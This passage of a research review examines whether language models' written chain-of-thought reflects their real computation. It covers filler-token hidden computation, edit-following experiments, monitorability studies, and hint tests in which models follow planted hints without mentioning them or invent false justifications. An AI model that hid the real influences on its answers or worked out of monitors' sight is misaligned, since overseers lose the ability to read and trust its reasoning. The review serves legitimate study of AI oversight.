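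Mathematicians call this composing permutations. In experiments by Li and colleagues, chain-of-thought greatly improved accuracy on this task, especially in transformers with few layers. Li and colleagues also proved that direct answers are limited to the class AC⁰. Other researchers had earlier set a looser limit, TC⁰, whose circuits can also take majority votes. Most complexity theorists believe that even TC⁰ circuits can't follow five cups through arbitrarily long lists, but nobody has proved it.

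These theorems concern lists that grow without limit, so researchers have to measure whether a particular model with 60 layers can follow five swaps or 500.

### Counting the steps

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a path-finding puzzle. Several paths of equal length lead out from a starting point, and the model has to name the first stop on the path that ends at a given target. If the paths are A–B–C, D–E–F and G–H–I and the target is I, the model can trace back from I to H to G. It can't find the answer by looking at A, D and G alone. Longer paths take more steps, but the method stays the same.

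The researchers trained models on paths of a single length, giving them only the correct answers. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters and a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion both learned to handle three stops. OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters reached five. Outsiders can't train GPT-5.4, so the researchers only prompted it, with its reasoning switched off. It reached five stops without sample puzzles and seven with them.

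These figures are generous, because a model passed if it was clearly better than chance for at least one of the five path counts tested, even if it made many mistakes. Size helped more with the number of paths than with their length. The 7-billion-parameter model perfectly solved three-stop puzzles with ten paths, which the tiny transformer couldn't do at all, but it failed on every four-stop puzzle.

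When the researchers trained models to write out the trace, the models solved paths of 20 stops, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates. This result overstates the benefit of writing, because the written examples also taught the models the method. Finding the method seems to be much of the difficulty. Models trained on five-stop puzzles could solve some with eight stops, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight stops never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers trained on both short and long puzzles learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in one pass.

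So the limit of five to seven steps seems to come from how developers currently train models, and a developer who tried to raise it might well succeed. Ordinary tasks may also have shortcuts that this puzzle was designed to exclude, so a model could answer them directly without following every step.

### Minutes of mathematics

Another approach is to measure how long a person would need for the problems a model can solve without written reasoning. In its risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used maths problems, with difficulty estimates, from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for problems the model gets right half the time. Without written reasoning, the horizon was about 2.4 minutes for both Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5. It rose to about 3.3 minutes for both when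 the prompt included five repeats of the problem.

Opus 4.6 also scored highly without reasoning on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition where most problems take experienced people at least ten minutes. Anthropic attributes this to test material probably having leaked into the training data, not to strong hidden reasoning.

A problem that leaked into the training data still counts as easy under the hypothesis, because the model can answer it without writing any reasoning. But if the model recalls the answer and then writes a full solution, the solution describes a calculation that didn't produce the answer. High accuracy without chain-of-thought can therefore come from either calculation or memory, and written reasoning is more likely to be misleading when the model recalled the answer.

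### Dots, counting and repeated prompts

Researchers call text that adds no content to a prompt "filler". In the 2023 Anthropic study, replacing the reasoning with dots did not help. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) reports similar results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. In one test, the model had to write "a b c d e" before solving a maths problem.

Filler could help in principle, because each dot passes through all the layers and the model can use it to work on part of the problem. Later tokens can use the results through attention. But a dot is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it can't carry a result from a late layer back to the first one, as a written number can. Filler therefore lets a model do more work in parallel, but not carry out a longer chain of dependent steps.

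In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that small transformers can learn to use filler, but only with special training on reasoning for the same task whose parts could be worked out in parallel. Pfau and colleagues also warned that the failures of the 2023 models might not carry over to larger ones.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports Greenblatt's finding that recent commercial models benefit from filler without being trained to use it. On questions that chain three facts together, adding 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34%.

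Most of Brauer and colleagues' results come from three models whose internal activations outsiders can examine. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 were not trained to reason at length. Kimi K2.5 was, but the researchers suppressed its reasoning. The four tasks were:

- One fact: add 93 to the age at which Mozart died.
- Two facts: add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.
- Last letter: give the last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state.
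- Equations: given that ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, find 3da − 79.

The table shows direct accuracy without and with filler between the question and the answer.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 54% → 72% | – | – |
| Two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| Last letter | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | – |
| Equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

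The researchers tried several types and lengths of filler and appear to quote some of the best results, which may exaggerate the smaller gains. But on the equations, every length produced a significant improvement in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Dots, numbers and letters in order worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question didn't help, presumably because the model had no question to process yet.

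A fourth model, Qwen 3 with 480 billion parameters, improved only from 43% to 47% on last letters and did not improve on addition.

A related trick is to repeat part or all of the prompt. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that repeating the question made no difference on three sets of reading and general-knowledge questions. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the entire prompt and tested seven models, without reasoning, on a range of benchmarks. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none.

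Part of this gain probably has little to do with hidden reasoning. A transformer reads from left to right, so if the answer options come before the question, it processes them without access to the question. When it processes the second copy of the prompt, it can use the whole of the first. The benefit was larger when the options came first. In the most extreme case, a model had to find the 25th name in a list of 50, and the request came after the list. Repeating the prompt raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21% to 97%.

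When models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt made a significant difference in only 6 of 28 comparisons, five of them improvements. Leviathan and colleagues note that written reasoning often begins by restating the prompt anyway.

They also tried padding the prompt with full stops and found no improvement, although DeepSeek V3 was among their models. This seems to conflict with the table above, but the two experiments used different benchmarks and very different prompts. Leviathan and colleagues told the models to ignore the full stops because they were irrelevant, whereas Brauer and colleagues showed the models five solved examples that contained filler. The padding result therefore doesn't show that these models can't make use of full stops.

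### What happens over the dots

Better accuracy alone doesn't prove that a model calculates anything over the dots, so Brauer and colleagues looked for intermediate results with a "logit lens", which shows what token a middle layer's activations would predict if they came from the last layer. For two-fact questions, the first number appeared over the early dots and the second over later ones. When the model answered correctly, their sum appeared just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but their sum didn't, so the model had remembered the facts but failed to add them.

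To test whether the answer depends on this information, the researchers took pairs of equation problems with the same arithmetic but a different middle value, and copied the model's stored activations for the dots from one problem to the other. This changed the answer in 35% of cases, but the model gave the other problem's answer in only 6%. That answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible tokens. The dots influence the answer, but the model evidently draws on other information too.

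The equation results also give some support to the idea that filler adds room for computation but not depth. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared in order through the layers at the position where the model answered. With filler dots, they appeared in the same order but were spread over many positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This is a visual comparison on one task, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim it proves the methods are different.

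Filler matters for oversight because it can let a model do more computation without showing any of it in the text. A model can also write the filler itself. After seeing examples and an instruction not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5 did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 46%.

Someone with access to the activations can recover some of what is missing from the text. Brauer and colleagues gave the tokens from the logit lens to another language model, which identified the hidden values in 82% to 94% of the questions answered correctly. They chose tasks whose intermediate values are easy to name, such as a number or a city. A hidden intention would be harder to read, and nobody had trained these models to conceal anything.

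These results also make the tests of reliance harder to interpret. The 2023 researchers concluded that written reasoning helps because of what it says, partly because dots didn't help. With newer models, some of the benefit could come from having more tokens. If deleting a paragraph changes a model's answer, the model may have needed the paragraph's content or just the extra tokens. Replacing the paragraph with filler of the same length would help separate these explanations, although none of these studies shows whether ordinary prose works as well as dots.

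The share of questions that a model can answer directly, p in the earlier formula, also depends on the prompt. For DeepSeek V3 on the equations, p is 31% without dots in the prompt and 61% with them. Researchers who ask for an immediate answer may therefore classify a question as hard when the model could have solved it without written steps if the prompt had included extra tokens such as dots.

### Whether easy questions become a larger share

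Models seem to be getting better at answering without writing anything down, though unevenly. Kimi K2.5 scored about 12 points higher than Kimi K2 on both two-fact questions and equations, before any filler. Anthropic found no difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on maths. On the path-finding puzzle without samples, GPT-5.4 could go only one step further than GPT-4o, which Xu and colleagues consider a much less capable model overall. These few comparisons use different tasks and don't establish how fast the ability is growing.

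As models get better at answering a fixed benchmark without chain-of-thought, they must eventually need it less, because accuracy with chain-of-thought can't exceed 100%. But the tasks people give models aren't fixed. Suppose a model can complete 100 of the tasks people want done, 40 of them without chain-of-thought, and its successor can complete 200, 60 of them without it. The successor can do 50% more tasks without chain-of-thought, but they make up 30% of the tasks it can complete, down from 40%.

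Similarly, only the larger of the two Gemma 2 models in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* gained from reasoning on yes-or-no logic questions. If we assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses yes or no with equal probability, the smaller model could solve about 25% of the questions with or without reasoning, while the larger one could solve about 31% without it and 79% with it. The larger model could answer more questions directly, but these made up a much smaller share of the questions it could solve than they did for the smaller model.

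Researchers could test whether this is typical by measuring the time horizons of successive models with and without reasoning on the same new problems. Anthropic's figures of 2.4 and 3.3 minutes are only for time horizons without reasoning. If the horizon with reasoning grows faster, the range of problems that need written steps is widening.

Even this wouldn't show how often people ask for such things, since most requests may be simple. To measure that, developers could regularly take a random sample of real requests and have the current model answer each one with and without reasoning. The share of requests where reasoning improves the result would show how much of the model's actual work still depends on it. When testing without reasoning, developers would also need to try filler and repeated prompts, or they would underestimate what the model can do without written reasoning.

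## Whether larger models rely less when a task needs written steps

Some tasks are too hard for any of the models being compared to solve without writing out their steps. If the ease hypothesis is right, larger models should rely on their written steps at least as much as smaller ones do on these tasks. Xin, an independent researcher, published the most direct test of this in October 2026. In that test, false steps changed larger models' answers more often than smaller models' answers, the reverse of the best-known trend from 2023.

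### Four boxes and a false line

The task resembles the puzzle with the coloured cups. The letters A to D start in boxes 1 to 4, and the model is given a list of boxes to swap. Xin showed each model three solved examples in which every line gives the swap and then the contents of all four boxes. The table shows the steps for an invented problem. In the right-hand column, an experimenter has replaced the arrangement after the second swap, and the model has carried on from there.

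| Step | Correct solution | Solution with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| Swap 1 and 3 | C B A D | C B A D |
| Swap 2 and 4 | C D A B | B D C A (planted) |
| Swap 1 and 2 | D C A B | D B C A |
| Swap 3 and 4 | D C B A | D B A C |

The planted line is wrong but valid, because it still has one letter in each box. A model that follows the edit applies the last two swaps to that line and answers DBAC. A model that recovers answers DCBA. Any other arrangement means the model made a further mistake. A simple program can therefore sort the answers into these three groups exactly, whereas Jia and Mu needed a language model to judge many of theirs.

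Xin wrote 300 problems for each of six lengths, from 2 to 24 swaps, which gives 1,800 edited solutions per model. The models also answered every problem twice, once with their own written steps and once with only an answer line.

The study covers 25 open models, one of them a compressed copy of another. Ten are Qwen3 models, in five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each size comes in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, trained further as an assistant. The others include three Gemma 3 models, three Llama 3 models and eight snapshots of OLMo 2 from different points in its training. The table gives percentages for the post-trained Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. "Steps correct" is how often a model's own unedited steps were right up to the point where the edit would go.

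| Model | Steps correct | Direct accuracy, 2 swaps | Direct accuracy, 4 or more swaps | Followed the edit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 23 | 9 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 93 | 23 | 5 | 85 | 1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 96 | 46 | 5 | 91 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 89 | 45 | 5 | 94 | 1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 100 | 58 | 4 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 40 | 11 | 5 | 27 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94 | 20 | 4 | 85 | 0 |
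| Gemma 3 12B | 100 | 43 | 5 | 98 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85 | 27 | 4 | 73 | 2 |

Guessing among the 24 possible arrangements would score about 4%. With four or more swaps, no model does meaningfully better than that without written steps, but the largest Qwen3 model solves nearly every problem with them, even at 24 swaps. This makes the task suitable for testing the hypothesis, and larger models in all three families follow the edit more often. In the base versions of Qwen3, the rate also rises, from 16% at 0.6 billion parameters to 97% at 14 billion.

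There is no sign here of the more worrying possibility, that h also falls with model size. In the earlier formula, h is the chance that reasoning changes the answer on questions a model can't answer directly.

### How much of the rise is reliance

Xin's other main result is that more capable models follow edits more often. Across all 25 models, the rate of edit-following has a 0.99 correlation with the accuracy of the written steps, which is stronger than the link with accuracy in the 2024 replication. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion get similar shares of their steps right, and both follow 85% of edits.

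Xin points out that part of this is unavoidable, because a model that can't keep track of the boxes can't carry a false arrangement forward either. Xin therefore looked separately at problems where a model's own steps had been correct up to the edit. The smallest post-trained Qwen3 model followed 44% of edits on these problems, compared with 18% overall. Among the 12 models that got at least half of their steps right by this measure, larger models still followed more edits (rank correlation 0.80). Xin concludes that small models rely on their steps less than large ones do, even on problems where those steps are correct.

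That conclusion goes too far, because the check covers only the steps before the edit. To count as following the edit, a model must also carry out every remaining swap correctly. If the edit comes after the second of 24 swaps, a model that gets each swap right 95% of the time would complete the remaining 22 correctly only about a third of the time (0.95²² ≈ 0.32). It would therefore seem to follow only about a third of these edits, even if it continued from the false line every time.

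The failures of the small models fit this explanation. The smallest base Qwen3 model followed the edit in 16% of cases, recovered in 4%, and gave some other wrong arrangement in 77%. Counting only the cases where it followed the edit or recovered, it followed the edit about 80% of the time, and luck could account for many of its recoveries. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters recovered in only 2% of cases, and its score is low mainly because 54% of its edited solutions ended without a readable answer. So the small models also seem to rely on the written steps, but they often fail to continue them correctly.

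The correlation of 0.80 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because eight of the 12 models are base and post-trained versions of the same four sizes of Qwen3. A useful control would give each model the same opening steps without the false line and count how often it finishes correctly. If a model follows false lines as often as it completes true ones, it relies on both equally, and any remaining difference between sizes is a difference in skill. Xin's data therefore better support the claim that reliance doesn't fall with size on this task than the claim that it rises.

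Two side results count against other explanations for the upward trend. Post-training made little difference on this task, although Lanham and colleagues had suspected that a model trained only to continue text might stick more closely to what it has written. From 4 billion parameters up, base and post-trained Qwen3 models differed in edit-following by less than 3 percentage points on problems where their own steps had been right. Xin also had to compress the largest models to fit them on a single graphics card. Compression probably didn't create the trend, because it lowered edit-following from 91% to 87% in a test on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

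The OLMo snapshots were meant to show whether reliance changes with the amount of training data, but none learned the task well enough to tell.

### Testing the explanation on short problems

Xin sees no contradiction with the results from 2023. When a model can do a task internally, its written steps may be redundant, and a larger model may answer correctly regardless of their content. But if a task needs more successive steps than the model can do internally, the model has to do the computation in the written steps, and a more capable model carries them out more reliably. Whether reliance rises or falls with size would then depend on how hard the task is for the models.

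The two studies might also agree because Xin's models were too small to show a fall in reliance. In the 2023 study, reliance on most tasks rose up to 13 billion parameters and fell only beyond that. Xin's largest model has 14 billion. Parameter counts from 2023 and 2026 aren't equivalent, because newer models can do far more at the same size, but Xin has no data on the sizes at which reliance fell in the 2023 study.

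The two-swap problems allow a better test. Direct accuracy on them rose from 9% in the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58% in the largest. The largest model is right essentially every time when it writes its steps, so removing them changes 42% of its answers on two-swap problems and about 96% on longer ones. If we measure reliance by removing the steps, as the 2023 study did to compare model sizes, both halves of Xin's explanation hold, since larger models need the written steps less often on short problems but no less often on long ones.

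The first half is harder to confirm if we test reliance by changing a step. Xin expects larger models to eventually follow edits less often on two-swap problems, but doesn't report how often models followed edits at each problem length. The published totals still let us calculate a lower limit. The largest post-trained Qwen3 model failed to follow only about 7 of its 1,800 edits. Even if all of those failures were among the 300 two-swap problems, it followed more than 97% of the edits there. It must therefore have followed a false step on nearly all the problems it could have answered without steps. The same calculation for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model gives at least 90%, although that model could solve 43% of the two-swap problems directly.

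So the expected fall in reliance had not begun at 14 billion parameters, and being able to answer without written steps does not by itself keep a model from following a false step. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* found a similar pattern on questions about anachronisms, where deleting the reasoning changed few answers but misleading reasoning changed most of them.

This also casts doubt on Xin's account of why models follow edits on longer problems. Xin says a model could recover only by silently redoing every swap from the start, but the last correct arrangement is still in the text, on the line above the false one. In the worked example, that line is CBAD, and swapping 2 and 4 and then 1 and 2 gives DCAB, the correct next line. The largest Qwen3 model solves two-swap problems like this directly more often than not, yet it almost never recovered.

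The model may follow the edit because of the prompt's format. All three solved examples proceed line by line without a correction, so the natural continuation is to apply the next swap to the latest arrangement. If so, following the edit shows that the model used the written state, as Xin says, but not that it had no other way to answer. Xin also accepts that the model might be doing some parallel internal computation that doesn't affect the answer.

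A model can't follow more than 100% of edits, so for models above 14 billion parameters the score can only stay level or drop. Xin fitted a curve to the Qwen3 results that puts the halfway point at about 1 billion parameters, but the formula makes the curve level off at 100%, so it can't predict a later fall. Larger models may also be able to do more swaps without written steps. GPT-5.4 could manage five to seven dependent steps this way on the path-finding puzzle, so models of that class might be able to solve four-swap problems directly. For this reason, Xin names direct accuracy as the figure to watch.

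The study covers one artificial task, and Xin switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before starting its solution. With that mode on, a model might copy the right arrangement from its thinking, as the distilled model in Jia and Mu's study may have done. This test would not detect that form of reliance.

Some evidence from ordinary questions supports the same division between short and long problems. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* found that, without reasoning, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters answered 23.1% of GSM8K's school maths problems correctly, and one with 32 billion answered 39.9%. Accuracy without reasoning fell sharply as the number of dependent steps increased, while accuracy with reasoning hardly changed, leaving a gap of 50 to 75 percentage points on the problems with the most steps. The paper tested only three models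 and treats the effect of size as suggestive.

### Recomputing an answer is not ignoring the text

On the same school maths problems, larger models resist planted errors better than smaller ones, which seems to contradict Xin's result. *Fragile Thoughts* gave each of 13 models the opening steps of worked solutions to 100 problems, with the result of one calculation changed in each, and had the model finish them. The table shows the effect on the eight models with published parameter counts. The paper could only estimate the sizes of the other five.

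| Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy with correct steps (%) | Accuracy with the error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 95 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 96 | 61 |
| Ministral 8B | 8 | 98 | 69 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 99 | 94 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 99 | 96 |
| Mistral Large | 675 | 97 | 89 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685 | 98 | 92 |

The four small models lost between 29 and 58 points, and the four large ones between 3 and 8. Differences of a few points mean little with 100 problems, so the data don't show any further improvement above 109 billion parameters. The large models use only part of their network for each token, so their total parameter counts are hard to compare with those of the small ones.

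In one problem with a planted error, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more from a friend, and gives away half of the total. The planted line was 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, Jethro has $20, and Carmen needs $7 more to have twice as much as he does. The planted line was 40 − 7 = 89. Google's Gemini 3 Flash went back to the question, recalculated Jethro's money, wrote that Carmen had $33, and called the earlier figure a typo.

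A test that checks only the final answer would record Gemini as unaffected by the written steps, but the model wrote out the calculation again and took its answer from that. As with Gemma's recoveries on GSM8K, this doesn't show that it could have answered without any steps. The models probably couldn't have given most of these answers directly if a 32-billion-parameter model gets only about 40% of such problems right that way, though the much larger models in *Fragile Thoughts* may do better.

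Another test in the paper has the same weakness. The researchers cut the solution short and added "Therefore, the answer is:", which should force the model to answer early. Most large models lost no accuracy, and the paper suggests that larger models can fill in missing steps internally. But one of its examples suggests a simpler reason, that models can write out the missing steps. The solution in that example was meant to compare two routes for a car journey but was cut off after the first, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out the calculation for the second instead of answering immediately. The smallest Ministral model guessed when the solution to a problem about two people's ages was cut off in a similar way.

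Xin reconciles the two studies by saying that an arithmetic error contradicts information in the question, so a capable model can recompute the right value, whereas a false arrangement is valid in itself. This explains only part of the difference, because a model could also check the arrangement against the line above it. Two other differences may matter as much. The maths prompts let models comment and start again, while the box-swap prompts set a strict pattern. Some of the arithmetic errors are also obviously wrong, such as 40 − 7 = 89.

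Size can't be the whole explanation either, because two models were tested in both studies. Llama 3.1 8B followed 73% of the false arrangements, but a false calculation lowered its accuracy on maths problems by only 35 points. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 85% and 56 points. The measures aren't identical, but the same models appear to have been more likely to build on a false arrangement than on a false sum. Xin is right that resisting errors and depending on written steps can both increase with size, because a model that checks its work needs somewhere to write the correction.

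### What happens to monitoring as models grow

Xin's results cover only small open models. For models closer to the frontier, the best evidence on size is about monitorability, which is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict properties of a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. For example, the monitor might have to tell whether the model cheated on a coding task or used a hint.

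Monitorability is different from reliance. A model can depend on every line of its working and still leave out the remark in the prompt that led it to write a false figure. The explanation about Paris in the first section would show a monitor exactly how the model got its answer, although the model didn't need it. Monitorability and reliance are related because a computation that has to pass through the text is harder to hide from a monitor. Xin mentions a benchmark called MonitorBench, on which stronger models were generally harder to monitor. Monitors did better when the factors behind a decision shaped the intermediate reasoning and not just the final answer.

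OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of three kinds. In the first, researchers change something in the model's situation and check whether a monitor can identify why the model's behaviour changed. In the second, the monitor has to identify which of a few possible methods the model used to reach a solution, such as which theorem it used in a proof. In the third, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.

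Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. The company also checked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found no meaningful decline, though it cautions that much larger runs might cause one.

To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained a series of models with progressively more and wider layers. The largest took about 100 times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. OpenAI then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. The researchers varied how long each model reasoned and compared monitorability between models that performed equally well on three sets of science, maths and programming problems.

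OpenAI's researchers expected larger models to be less monitorable at equal performance, because a larger model does more computation per token and so can work out more without writing it down. The results broadly matched this expectation. In general, a developer planning to run a large model with little reasoning could instead run a smaller one with more reasoning, which would perform similarly and be easier to monitor. Doing so would take more computation per answer and slightly reduce ability, a trade-off OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

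This is what we would expect if larger models do more of the same work internally. The comparison also holds performance roughly constant, which is necessary for testing Lanham and colleagues' advice to use a smaller model. But it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because a small model has to write more to match a large one, and longer reasoning makes any model easier to monitor. The small model's advantage may come from the extra text as much as from its size. Letting the large model reason for longer would also make it easier to monitor, but the two models' performance would then no longer match.

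Caution is also needed because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's results departed noticeably from the pattern of the others, possibly by chance. The performance tests were also similar to the training tasks. Most importantly, the evaluations don't remove or change the written steps, so they can't show whether the larger models' answers depended on them less.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave no cause, so the decline is not evidence that easier questions are responsible.

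A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), looked for causes more generally, using two stand-ins for monitorability: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. The study found that models reasoned better without written steps when their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and that some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over the chain of thought. Pachocki calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

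Only the first of these routes resembles the ease hypothesis. Fewer tasks would require a model to write anything down. Greater control over what a model writes could weaken monitoring even on tasks that need written steps, because the model might still be able to choose what to leave out.

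## Whether easy questions explain reasoning that leaves out real influences

Models sometimes adopt an answer that an experimenter planted in the prompt but never mention the hint in their written reasoning. The ease hypothesis explains why a model may not need its reasoning, but it doesn't obviously explain why that reasoning leaves out something that changed the answer.

People who hold the third position think these omissions are the most important failure, and look for causes other than how easy the questions are. Omissions seem to be more common on harder questions, and they also occur on questions that a model can't answer without reasoning, which supports this view. But models rarely leave out a hint that takes some work to use, which is evidence against it.

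### The hint test

In the usual experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question, say with D. The experimenter then asks the same question with a hint that points to C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and the experimenter checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. The disclosure rate is the share of these switches in which it does.

The test comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist explains that the paper used sets of similar prompts that differed in some biasing feature. The feature affected the final answer but didn't appear in the reasoning, so the answer can't have depended on the written reasoning alone.

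Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes the same test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option and invented metadata that contained the answer. Averaged over all types of hint, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. Some prompts told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer and could decide whether to use it. The rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1 on the group of hints that included these prompts.

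Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so the models weren't just being brief. In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models during training for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. They often invented reasons why the wrong answer was right, which is worse than an omission because the stated argument isn't why the model chose the answer.

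The exact rates are less certain. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* describes a 2026 rerun on 30 models by an automated research system built at Redwood Research. R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Anthropic had reported, and its reasoning seemed to acknowledge them much more often. Part of the difference may come from the language model used to judge the reasoning, because an older judge gave a figure close to Anthropic's.

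The judges disagreed about one question in which a buyer wanted to enforce an oral price against a written contract. R1 worked through the law, chose option B, and added that the metadata confirmed it. The older judge counted this as disclosure, but the newer one did not, on the grounds that R1 would have reached B anyway.

Zaman and Srivastava, who regard many omissions as incomplete explanations, tested whether models would mention a hint if given more attempts, taking 128 samples per question. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint about the professor at least once in 16 attempts, while two Llama models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint came from metadata or from black squares marking the suggested option.

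Even the Gemma result is weaker than it sounds, because if each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would contain at least one mention about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). The result does show that the model can mention the professor, so it isn't leaving out the influence because it can't put it into words. But someone who monitors a model normally has only the response it gave.

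### A hard question with an easy hint

If models left hints out of their reasoning because the questions were easy, they should disclose hints more often on harder questions. But in Anthropic's results, models disclosed them less often on average when the questions were harder.

Anthropic also tried to raise disclosure by making reasoning more useful, because it had noticed that reasoning which omitted a hint seldom helped the model reach its answer. It trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems, expecting the model to depend more on its written steps and so mention hints more often. Disclosure at first rose from its starting level by 63% on MMLU and 41% on the harder GPQA. It then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, and much more training didn't raise it further.

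This is the best evidence from the hint test for the third position. Harder questions and more useful reasoning should both have helped, but neither helped much.

But a hint can be easy to use even when the question is hard. A graduate-level chemistry question from GPQA may take a page of working to solve, while a model that reads that a professor favours A can answer A without any working. Training on hard maths gives a model practice in using written steps for maths, but it doesn't make the hint any harder to copy.

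In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how easy such hints are to interpret. Researchers showed models only the hint and asked which answer it pointed to, without letting them reason. They called a hint trivial if the model answered correctly at least 99% of the time. They tested three of Anthropic's hints (the professor, the metadata, and a piece of code that appeared to reveal the scoring), and all three were trivial for every model in the study.

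A hard question may also make an easy hint more attractive. In the Redwood rerun, almost all of the 30 models followed wrong hints more often on GPQA than on MMLU, plausibly because a model that is unsure of its own answer has less reason to keep it. This result doesn't show how often models disclose the hints they follow.

Some of the drop in disclosure on GPQA may come from the mix of right and wrong hints. All 30 models disclosed a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. A right hint can only change an answer that would otherwise have been wrong, and models get more questions wrong on GPQA. If an experiment uses both kinds of hint, right hints will therefore make up more of the cases in its GPQA average, which lowers the disclosure rate.

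Some of those cases aren't really omissions either, because a model that solves a problem on its second attempt without using the hint has nothing to disclose. When the Redwood system reran the same questions without a hint, models solved about 41% of them at least once in five attempts. Removing these questions reduced the difference between wrong and right hints to 19 points. The effect on Anthropic's comparison depends on its mix of hints.

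Anthropic acknowledges that its questions weren't hard enough to force the models to use their reasoning, and that it might be harder for models to leave out their real reasons on tasks that require that reasoning.

### Hints that take work to use

In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues respond to earlier experiments in which models' reasoning left out real influences. They distinguish reasoning as rationalisation, which is post hoc, from reasoning as computation, which a model has to write out because the task is too hard to do without it. Their main argument is that the earlier experiments found omissions only in rationalisation.

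In one test of this explanation, Google's Gemini models answered GPQA questions with two kinds of hint. A simple hint stated the answer. A complex hint might number the options A = 0, B = 1 and so on, then give the correct option as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder after dividing X + D by 4. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, so the hint points to C.

The models often adopted simple hints without mentioning them. When given a complex hint, they chose the hinted option about as often as with no hint, and when they did use the hint, they worked it out in their written reasoning.

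Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. For each model, they picked 60 GPQA questions that it answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, and added hints pointing to wrong options. They measured how often the model chose the hinted option without disclosing the hint, minus how often it chose that option with no hint. The difference for simple hints ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but it never exceeded 5 points for complex hints.

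This is a forum post, and 5 points on 60 questions is three questions. The figure for GPT-5.5 is also less certain because, according to the Redwood rerun, outsiders see only a summary of the reasoning in OpenAI's commercial models, and a summary might leave out a mention that was in the original.

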